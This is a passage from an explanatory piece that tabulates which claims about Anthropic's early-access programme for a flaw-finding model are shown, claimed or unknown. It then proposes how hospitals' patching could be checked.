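| Access | About 50 partners had the model by May | Claimed |
| Access | Which applicants Anthropic turned down, and why | Unknown |
| Repair, partners' own code | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release | Shown |
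| Repair, partners' own code | Partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws | Claimed |
| Repair, open source | VulnCheck found 442 public records of flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic | Shown |
| Repair, open source | Maintainers have patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws | Claimed |
| Incident response | Anthropic cut off a stolen key to the model within 90 minutes of learning about it | Claimed |
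| Help for institutions | How many hospitals and utilities have installed the resulting patches | Unknown |

The answers marked "shown" are good news for organisations that write and repair their own software, and they justify giving those organisations early access to the next model of this kind. The programme hasn't yet done enough for open-source software, where, by Anthropic's own count, most reported flaws remain unpatched.

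The last row matters most to a hospital, and Anthropic can't fill it in alone. Once disclosure is safe, Anthropic could publish a list that matches its totals and shows the status of every reported flaw. Software suppliers could then report how many customers had installed each patch, and a health ministry could check a sample of hospitals. If most of the sample had patched the serious flaws before attackers used them, the programme would have worked for the people it was meant to protect.
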